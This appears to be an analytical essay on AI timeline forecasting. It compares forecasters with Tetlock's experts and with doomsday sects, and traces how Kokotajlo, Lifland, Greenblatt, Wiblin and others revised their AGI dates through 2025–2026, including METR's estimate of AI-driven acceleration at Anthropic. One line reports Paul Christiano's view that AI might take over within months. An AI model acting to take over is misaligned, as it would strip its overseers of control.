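These numbers determine how much the expert's confidence should rise or fall once the outcome is known. When Tetlock went back to the experts, those who had been right had raised their confidence by roughly the right amount, but those who had been wrong had lowered theirs far too little. The shortfall depended on how they thought. Tetlock called people who explain most things with one big idea hedgehogs, and people who combine many smaller ideas foxes. After a wrong forecast, foxes lowered their confidence by about 60% of the amount their own numbers implied, and hedgehogs by about 20%.

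Tetlock recorded seven defences that experts used to protect their views:

- The conditions for the forecast were never met, for instance because a government didn't fully adopt the policy in question.
- An outside shock changed the course of events.
- The predicted event nearly happened. Experts who had expected Soviet communism to survive could point to the failed coup of August 1991.
- Only the timing was wrong, so the event will still come.
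- Politics is too unpredictable for a single outcome to count against anyone.
- It was the right mistake to make, because overestimating a threat is safer than underestimating it.
- An improbable event happened to occur.

Experts who relied more on these defences tended to update less. That alone doesn't show the defences were false, because a forecaster with a good excuse should update less. Quebec's 1995 independence referendum failed by about one percentage point, so anyone who had given independence an even chance had little reason to admit a mistake. Tetlock rescored the forecasts with allowances for near misses and late events, which narrowed the gap between hedgehogs and foxes but did not close it.

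The better evidence of bias is that experts used these defences unevenly. Experts whose forecasts had failed were keen to discuss how easily things could have gone the other way, but those whose forecasts had succeeded seldom volunteered that they had nearly been wrong.

### How well the comparison fits AI forecasters

AI forecasters share several features with the groups that Festinger and his successors studied. They have issued dated warnings of possible catastrophe. Many work together, attend the same workshops and read the same forums. Some have made commitments that would be painful to see as mistakes, such as giving up a doctorate or rebuilding an organisation's strategy around AGI. These features roughly match Festinger's conditions about commitment and mutual support.

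His condition of deep conviction fits much less well. Camping's followers were more than 99% sure of their date, whereas early in 2026 Kokotajlo gave a 28% chance of top-expert-level AI before the next president takes office. Someone with that forecast who believed money would be worthless once such AI existed should still have preferred $7 in January 2029 to $5 immediately. Even at 65%, the top of the range Lifland and colleagues gave in November for such AI before 2028, $15 at the start of 2028 would be a better choice than $5 immediately.

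In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan made a bet of this kind with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Caplan paid him $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hadn't ended the world by 2030. The terms are equivalent to a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation. Many people borrow at higher rates without expecting the world to end, so Yudkowsky's acceptance is little evidence of how confident he was.

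It may also be hard to establish that an AI forecast has failed. Everyone in Missoula could tell that nuclear war had not begun, but people may still be arguing about whether AGI exists when the predicted date passes. The definition of a Superhuman AI Researcher depends on what a company would prefer to do without, which outsiders can't easily observe. AI forecasters can therefore find a face-saving explanation more easily than Jensen could.

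Measurable signs along the way distinguish AI forecasts from these prophecies only if forecasters choose the signs in advance. Chase cited a comet, an eclipse and a gathering of rival Baha'is in New York, among other signs, but he selected them because they fitted his date. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded numbers that *AI 2027* had published before anyone knew the outcome, and found that events were moving more slowly than in their scenario. AI forecasters also revise their dates before those dates arrive. Jensen's followers hedged in advance too, but a vague disclaimer leaves the official prediction in place, whereas a revised median gives critics a new number to score.

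The research therefore doesn't justify dismissing AI forecasters as another doomsday group, and a missed date wouldn't show that they had behaved like one. It does suggest some predictions that researchers could test if 2027 passes without a Superhuman AI Researcher and without a substantial slowdown:

- If AI safety resembles the Missoula sect, the people who published the dates will stay more confident than the people who planned around them. A survey could ask both groups the same questions now and again in early 2028.
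- If costly commitments make people defensive, those who gave up a degree or a job will lower their forecasts less than others who started with the same numbers.
- If Festinger was right, recruitment efforts will increase in 2028. The later studies of religious groups suggest that they will stay level or fall. Fellowships and student groups could count their events and invitations, though changes in funding would affect the totals too.
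- If forecasters start to protect themselves, their next predictions will concern smaller events, have vaguer deadlines or include more exemptions.

A forecaster can apply Tetlock's method by writing down three numbers before 2027 begins. Suppose a forecaster is 70% confident in a fast view of AI progress. They think a Superhuman AI Researcher has a 60% chance of arriving during 2027 if that view is right, and a 10% chance if a slower view is right. If the year passes without one, their confidence in the fast view should fall to 51%. If they updated as little as Tetlock's hedgehogs, it would fall only to 66%, and if they updated like his foxes, to about 59%. Stating in advance how large a slowdown would void the forecast also makes it harder to claim afterwards that the conditions were never met, which is one of the defences Tetlock heard.

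The same test applies to sceptics. A person who agrees with those two probabilities but gives the fast view only 30% should raise it to 72% if a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027. A hedgehog would raise it only to about 38%, perhaps after deciding that AI research was a special case or that the company had changed its definition. AI researchers have already had one large surprise of this kind, when AI solved a famous open problem in mathematics decades before their median date. Anyone who had treated such a result as a sign of AI that was still far off, but barely changed their timeline when it came in 2026, faces the same question as a forecaster whose early date has passed.

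## How AI forecasters revised their dates in 2025 and 2026

Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their median dates for AGI several years later during 2025, and earlier again during 2026, after surprises in both directions. They kept a dated record of what they said, so readers can check how they responded to each surprise.

The AI Futures Project compiled most of the history below. The April 2026 dates come from its later statement that both medians had moved earlier by about a year and a half.

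| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | – | Human-level machine intelligence |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – | Human-level machine intelligence |
| November 2020 | 2030 | – | "Point of no return" |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 | AGI (Kokotajlo), transformative AI (Lifland) |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 from December | 2050 | AGI |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 | AGI |
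| Around the end of 2024 | 2027 | 2032 | AGI |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | AGI |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | AGI |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | AGI |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI |

The early rows are approximate. Kokotajlo didn't state a median in 2018 or early 2020, so the AI Futures Project inferred one from the chance he gave to human-level AI by 2040, which was 30% in 2018 and 40% in early 2020. His November 2020 date was for the "point of no return", so part of the 20-year jump that year may come from a change in what he was forecasting. In November 2023 he gave the same year, 2027, for the automation of 99% of fully remote jobs.

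Lifland started with a much later date than Kokotajlo because he suspected that people drawn to AI safety were unusually likely to believe in short timelines. In 2022, he moved his date to 2050 after he and other forecasters had "badly underestimated" AI's progress on two tests. He moved it again, to 2038, after GPT-4.

### Why the dates moved later in 2025

The year 2025 began with great optimism about reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had released the first one, o1, in late 2024 and soon followed it with o3. Companies had trained these models by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that works best in mathematics and coding. Wiblin (2026) explained in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* that many people hoped the resulting skill would carry over to messier work, because an earlier method of training models to follow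 instructions had generalised surprisingly well.

During 2025 it became clear that the skill carried over much less than they had hoped. The new models were far better at mathematics and coding but still couldn't reliably book a flight or organise an event. Wiblin thought more than two thirds of their improvement came from giving them longer to think. Companies could go from almost no thinking time to a minute, but there weren't enough chips to give every question a hundred minutes. On Metaculus, the forecast date for AGI moved from July 2031 to November 2033 over the year.

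Kokotajlo and Lifland also had some reasons of their own. When Kokotajlo moved his forecast to 2028 in February, he thought a slowdown in pretraining had probably made him readier to accept Lifland and Jurkovic's argument. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns to predict text. In August he moved his forecast to the end of 2029 after a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt. Lifland moved his to 2033 in July, partly in response to "downlift", meaning evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down.

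They also corrected their model. In December, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. Much of the difference came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated. According to Wiblin, the team had also failed to account for improvements getting harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and including this added one or two years. So part of the 2025 delay came from fixing an old mistake, which would have been necessary even if AI had advanced as expected.

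### Greenblatt's update after GPT-5

In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt explained why he had lowered his chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. At the start of 2025 he had thought that AI might advance very quickly that year, perhaps reaching a time horizon of eight hours at 50% success by August. The time horizon did grow faster than in 2024, doubling about every 135 days instead of 185, but there was no very large jump, and much of the gain might have been a single step up when o3 appeared.

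The forecast for the nearer date fell further because early automation required several steps to happen quickly. Greenblatt thought AI would first need to complete month-long tasks 80% of the time. To reach that level by the start of 2028, the time horizon would have to double every 96 days, but he expected it to double every 170 days. After that, he thought AI would probably need more than a year to automate research engineering and several more months to automate the rest of AI research.

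Greenblatt disagreed with Kokotajlo mainly about these steps. Kokotajlo gave about a 35% chance that the time horizon would start doubling twice as fast before it reached a month, while Greenblatt gave 10–15%. Greenblatt also expected a longer gap between month-long tasks and automated research engineering.

One reader asked whether Greenblatt was reacting too strongly to GPT-5, which OpenAI might have designed to be cheap rather than as capable as possible. Greenblatt replied on the Redwood Research blog that most of the change in his forecast didn't come from GPT-5, and that he had only used its release as an occasion to write up the year so far. This fits his numbers, which depend on the trend over eight months and hardly at all on one model's score.

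### How coding agents brought the dates forward

Opinion shifted again in December 2025, when programmers using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 through its coding tool, Claude Code, found that it could work on a substantial project unsupervised. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known programmer, had called AI agents "slop" in October and thought they would need another decade. Two months later he compared the new ones to a powerful alien tool. Wiblin was still preparing his explanation of the earlier pessimism. He recorded it in late January and later called it perhaps the worst-timed thing he had ever published. The text version, 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, has an added note about the reversal.

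In his second account for 80,000 Hours, recorded in July 2026, Wiblin compared what had happened with his earlier explanation. As far as he could tell, nobody had solved the problems that sceptics thought were holding agents back, such as their inability to keep learning on the job, but the models had become reliable enough at each step to finish a long series of steps. He also largely withdrew his claim about thinking time. Redwood Research had found that AI's cost on METR's tasks stayed at around 3% of a person's, because the models were thinking for longer mainly on bigger tasks.

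Wiblin shortened his own timeline by about a year. In January he would have been shocked to see AI research fully automated in 2027, but thought it plausible by 2029 or 2030. By July he could imagine it in 2027 and found it plausible in 2028. AI was still bad at messy work, however, which was evidence for a longer timeline. An AI put in charge of a café in Stockholm had hired two baristas and obtained permits, but in two months the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000.

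In April 2026, the AI Futures Project made its first large shift back toward earlier dates. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had thought the time horizon was doubling every 5.5 months, but now thought it was doubling about every 4 months.

Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he reduced the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. This judgement is harder to check, and it accounts for around a third of his revision. It removes about 1.6 doublings, which together take roughly six months at his new rate.

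When Greenblatt again raised his estimate of the chance of early automation, he wrote on the Redwood Research blog that he had made a clear error. He had expected AI's time horizon to be about four times as long on tasks that are easy and cheap to check as on METR's tasks, but it seemed to be about 20 times as long. A reader of the AI Futures Project's April update pointed out that METR's trend alone would move the date when AI can do month-long tasks only about six months earlier, while Greenblatt's median had moved by two years. Greenblatt attributed the rest of the shift partly to faster progress and to AI giving researchers more help.

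### A new method in August

By August, the AI Futures Project preferred to forecast from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the simplest version of the method assumes that the amount above 1 doubles at a steady rate:

months until the Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. The amount above 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. If the true uplift were only 1.04, the lowest figure from METR's trial, the same calculation would give the spring of 2030.

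The full model also allows for AI speeding up its own development, and combines uplift with revenue and time horizons. All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, and he took this as a reason for more confidence. According to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, his median for the Automated Coder was now November 2027, Lifland's was January 2030, and their colleague Brendan Halstead's was January 2029. Kokotajlo and Lifland differed far more about late dates. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of arrival by April 2030, while Lifland reached 90% only in October 2070.

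### METR's report and the November update

From August to October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3.

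The published part of the evidence is an internal Anthropic index that combines many benchmarks. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR also guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

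Readers can't check most of the case for these conclusions. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers, and much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The redactions are a reason to give the report less weight than a fully public study, but METR had unusually good access and could state its main conclusions freely.

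Five days later, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress to about 1.7 times its normal rate. Simple arithmetic gives a similar result, since 80% of the 0.9 above the normal rate is 0.72, for a total of 1.72. They judged this speed-up to be five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although their last grading had put overall progress behind the scenario.

The figure came as a shock to them, since even Kokotajlo's August model, their most aggressive, had given it less than a 4% chance. Kokotajlo had also given even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029, whereas now the whole team thought 2027 likely, barring a deliberate slowdown. They tried several ways of estimating the date:

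| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent progress in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-ups that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up gained from each extra point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
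| Use a simple model of runaway software progress by the researcher Tom Davidson | During 2027 |
| Keep only the simulations in their own model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

These methods agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, because most use recent data from Anthropic. If METR or Anthropic's employees have overestimated the acceleration, several of the dates will be too early. Three methods also agreed in the August forecasts, shortly before a large surprise.

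The last method has another weakness. If the old model gave a 1.7-fold speed-up only a 4% chance, METR's report would have to be more than 24 times as likely with such a speed-up as without it to make the speed-up more likely than not. An estimate with such wide error bars probably isn't evidence that strong. Lifland and colleagues concluded instead that their model was wrong, which is a reasonable response to so large a surprise. But the February 2027 date comes from the few simulations in that model that happened to fit, and the team couldn't say with confidence why the rest didn't.

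### How much is AI speeding up researchers?

If AI is doubling the pace of progress, it must be speeding up researchers by much more than two. Cotra worked through the reasons:

1. Better models come from more computing power as well as better methods. If only the methods improve faster, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress.
2. Finding better methods requires experiments as well as researchers' time. If both matter equally and only researchers speed up, they must speed up by the square of that number, or four to nine times.
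3. Faster researchers use up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace requires still more, perhaps a factor of ten.

In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about 12 times as fast, which fits Cotra's estimate. She concluded that METR's report pointed to much shorter timelines than those of most outside researchers, including the *AI 2027* team.

Tadepalli at first accepted similar reasoning and published an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, but came to doubt that reasoning within weeks. Tadepalli calculated that if AI made researchers even seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to giving up its best models. OpenAI had asked its researchers a similar question. Their median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues, or 30% of their computing power, to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2,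 which implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

The two companies' figures aren't directly comparable. OpenAI's question measured the gain over an older model, GPT-5.2, so it leaves out whatever help that model already gave. But it did make people think about what they would give up, whereas people answering a quick poll may just remember their best day. The true figure is probably well below 12.

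Tadepalli also suspected that Anthropic had given its researchers more computing power for experiments. METR had ruled out faster growth in computing power for training as a major cause, but not faster growth in computing power for experiments. The latter is quite likely, since a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. In a model of Greenblatt's, doubling the growth of computing power for experiments multiplies overall progress by 1.24. If METR's figure of 1.9 is right, AI and everything else would then account for the remaining factor of about 1.5.

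These objections weaken the case for a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 but do not refute it. A 1.5x speed-up would still have surprised many forecasters a year earlier. Tadepalli more confidently rejected the forecast of superintelligence, which requires skill at far more than AI research.

### Do forecasters copy one another?

Kokotajlo, Lifland, Greenblatt and Cotra read and comment on each other's work, and this has influenced several of their revisions. Lifland shortened his timeline in mid-2024 at least partly because he was spending time with people whose timelines were shorter. In August 2026, Kokotajlo thought Anthropic's surveys suggested that uplift was doubling about every three and a half months, but he used five months, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. In the simple formula, this moves the forecast date for the Automated Coder from November 2027 to May 2028.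 Greenblatt, commenting on the AI Futures Project's April update, first placed himself between Kokotajlo and Lifland. After looking at his numbers more carefully, he moved close to Lifland and admitted that his views weren't very stable.

Deferring to a well-informed colleague can make a forecast more accurate. The harm comes when a reader treats the results as separate opinions. If forecasters are equally good and their errors are correlated, then:

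equivalent number of independent forecasters = number of forecasters ÷ (1 + (number − 1) × correlation)

Five forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.7 provide about as much information as 1.3 independent ones. Nobody has measured the correlation for this group, but it is probably high, especially in November, when they were all responding to the same report and even Tadepalli's criticism used Greenblatt's model.

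The forecasters don't simply repeat each other, though. In August their medians for the Automated Coder still ranged over more than two years, and Kokotajlo and Lifland gave very different chances of a long delay. Readers would learn more if each forecaster published a number before discussing it with the others. The August update partly achieved this, because each author chose inputs to the model separately. They admitted that they might still have favoured inputs that confirmed their existing views. They had tried not to look at the results while choosing, but Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before setting his inputs for it.

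### Do they overreact to the latest model?

Greenblatt estimated the chance of the same event by the same date three times, which allows a rough check on whether he changes his mind too much. His estimate of the chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 went from 25% to 15% and then to just under 30%. The squared changes add up to only about 0.03, while a rational forecaster who starts at 25% should expect a total of about 0.19 by the time the answer is known. Three forecasts are far too few to show that he is well calibrated, but they show no sign of overreaction, despite the reversal.

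Forecasters can also react too little. When Anthropic's Mythos model appeared in 2026, the company's index rose by six months' worth of progress in three months. In July, Wiblin thought this was probably a one-off gain from training a much larger model, because Mythos's successor seemed to return to the old trend, though he warned that he had only two data points. METR's estimate of faster progress since October 2025 now makes a one-off gain look less likely.

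In November, Mowshowitz thought some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as expected when it was only possible, while others were just catching up with evidence they should have accepted months earlier. He asked the second group what they had expected METR to find, given what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their progress.

He has a point, but METR's report was worth waiting for. AI companies have an interest in exaggerating, and their employees tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, so an outside estimate should move a forecast more than the companies' own statements do. Treating an estimate with a range of 1.3 to 3 as exactly 2 is harder to justify.

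Some of the people who shortened their timelines had been prominent sceptics about fast progress. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster whose interviews had helped spread the pessimism of late 2025, now expected superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher working for the US government, had written in March that timelines of one to four years were consistent with existing trends. By November he thought AI might take over within 6–12 months and called for a pause.

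### Five tests of recalibration

Forecasters who are recalibrating, and not just following prevailing opinion, should publish their numbers and reasons, revise in both directions, and change their forecasts by more than the passing of time explains. They should also admit errors and let their forecasts affect their plans.

The AI Futures Project and Greenblatt document their forecasts very well. Both give probabilities, their assumptions and the size of each change, and the AI Futures Project lets website visitors try other assumptions. Metaculus publishes a date, but a change in the date doesn't show why its users changed their minds. Wiblin explains his reasons at length but describes years as "imaginable" or "plausible", which nobody can score. The November update is harder to check than earlier ones because so much of METR's evidence is secret.

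Forecasters moved their dates both earlier and later in 2025 and 2026, whereas previous revisions had gone in only one direction. Lifland's median moved earlier at every recorded step from 2021 to April 2025, by 29 years in total. Median dates tend to move later when nothing happens, so this many moves earlier suggests that heَ started with a date that was much too late or learned too slowly from each surprise. The steps became smaller over time, from 10 and 12 years at first to one year in April 2025.

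The passing of time explains only part of the 2025 delay. Kokotajlo's median was about 29 months later in January 2026 than in April 2025. Based on his distribution from the start of 2025, nine uneventful months would account for roughly 14 of those 29 months. Time alone would probably explain a smaller share of Lifland's 42-month delay, since he gave less probability to the next few years. The Metaculus date slipped by 28 months in a year, perhaps half of it because of the passing of time. Waiting can't make a median earlier, so it doesn't explain the moves in 2026. Kokotajlo's date for the Automated Coder moved about two years earlier over eight months.

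Forecasters readily admitted errors, whether they had expected progress to be too fast or too slow. Greenblatt, Wiblin and Tadepalli each said what they had got wrong, as did Todd, whose forecasts from March 2025 had been too slow. In their November post, Lifland and colleagues discussed possible reasons for their model's failure and didn't use the defences that Tetlock heard from political experts. But in August, shortly before METR's report surprised them, they had said they felt "somewhat more confident". They admitted the mistake quickly, but their new forecast may contain a similar one that they haven't noticed.

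It is much harder to show that plans changed with forecasts. The clearest changes are in what people recommend. In 2023 Wiblin declined to sign a well-known call for a pause, but by July 2026 he thought the benefits of slowing AI would soon outweigh the drawbacks. After METR's report, Lifland and colleagues called it "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow development. There is less evidence that organisations moved staff or money in response to the revisions. 80,000 Hours adopted a later date on its strategy page shortly before many forecasters moved theirs earlier. Some of this stability is sensible, because an organisation that had reorganised around the later dates forecast in January 2026 would have had reason to reverse by April.

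Plans also depend on whether anyone will slow AI down, which the November forecast deliberately leaves out. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, published on 1 December, Nardo (2026) argued that AI forecasters have a good record on technology but a worse one on politics, and that politics will increasingly decide what happens. The AI Futures Project's August grading of its own scenario supports this. The scenario predicted that China would bring its AI companies together in a national effort by mid-2026, which doesn't seem to have happened, and the team's largest numerical error was about how much the public would care about AI.
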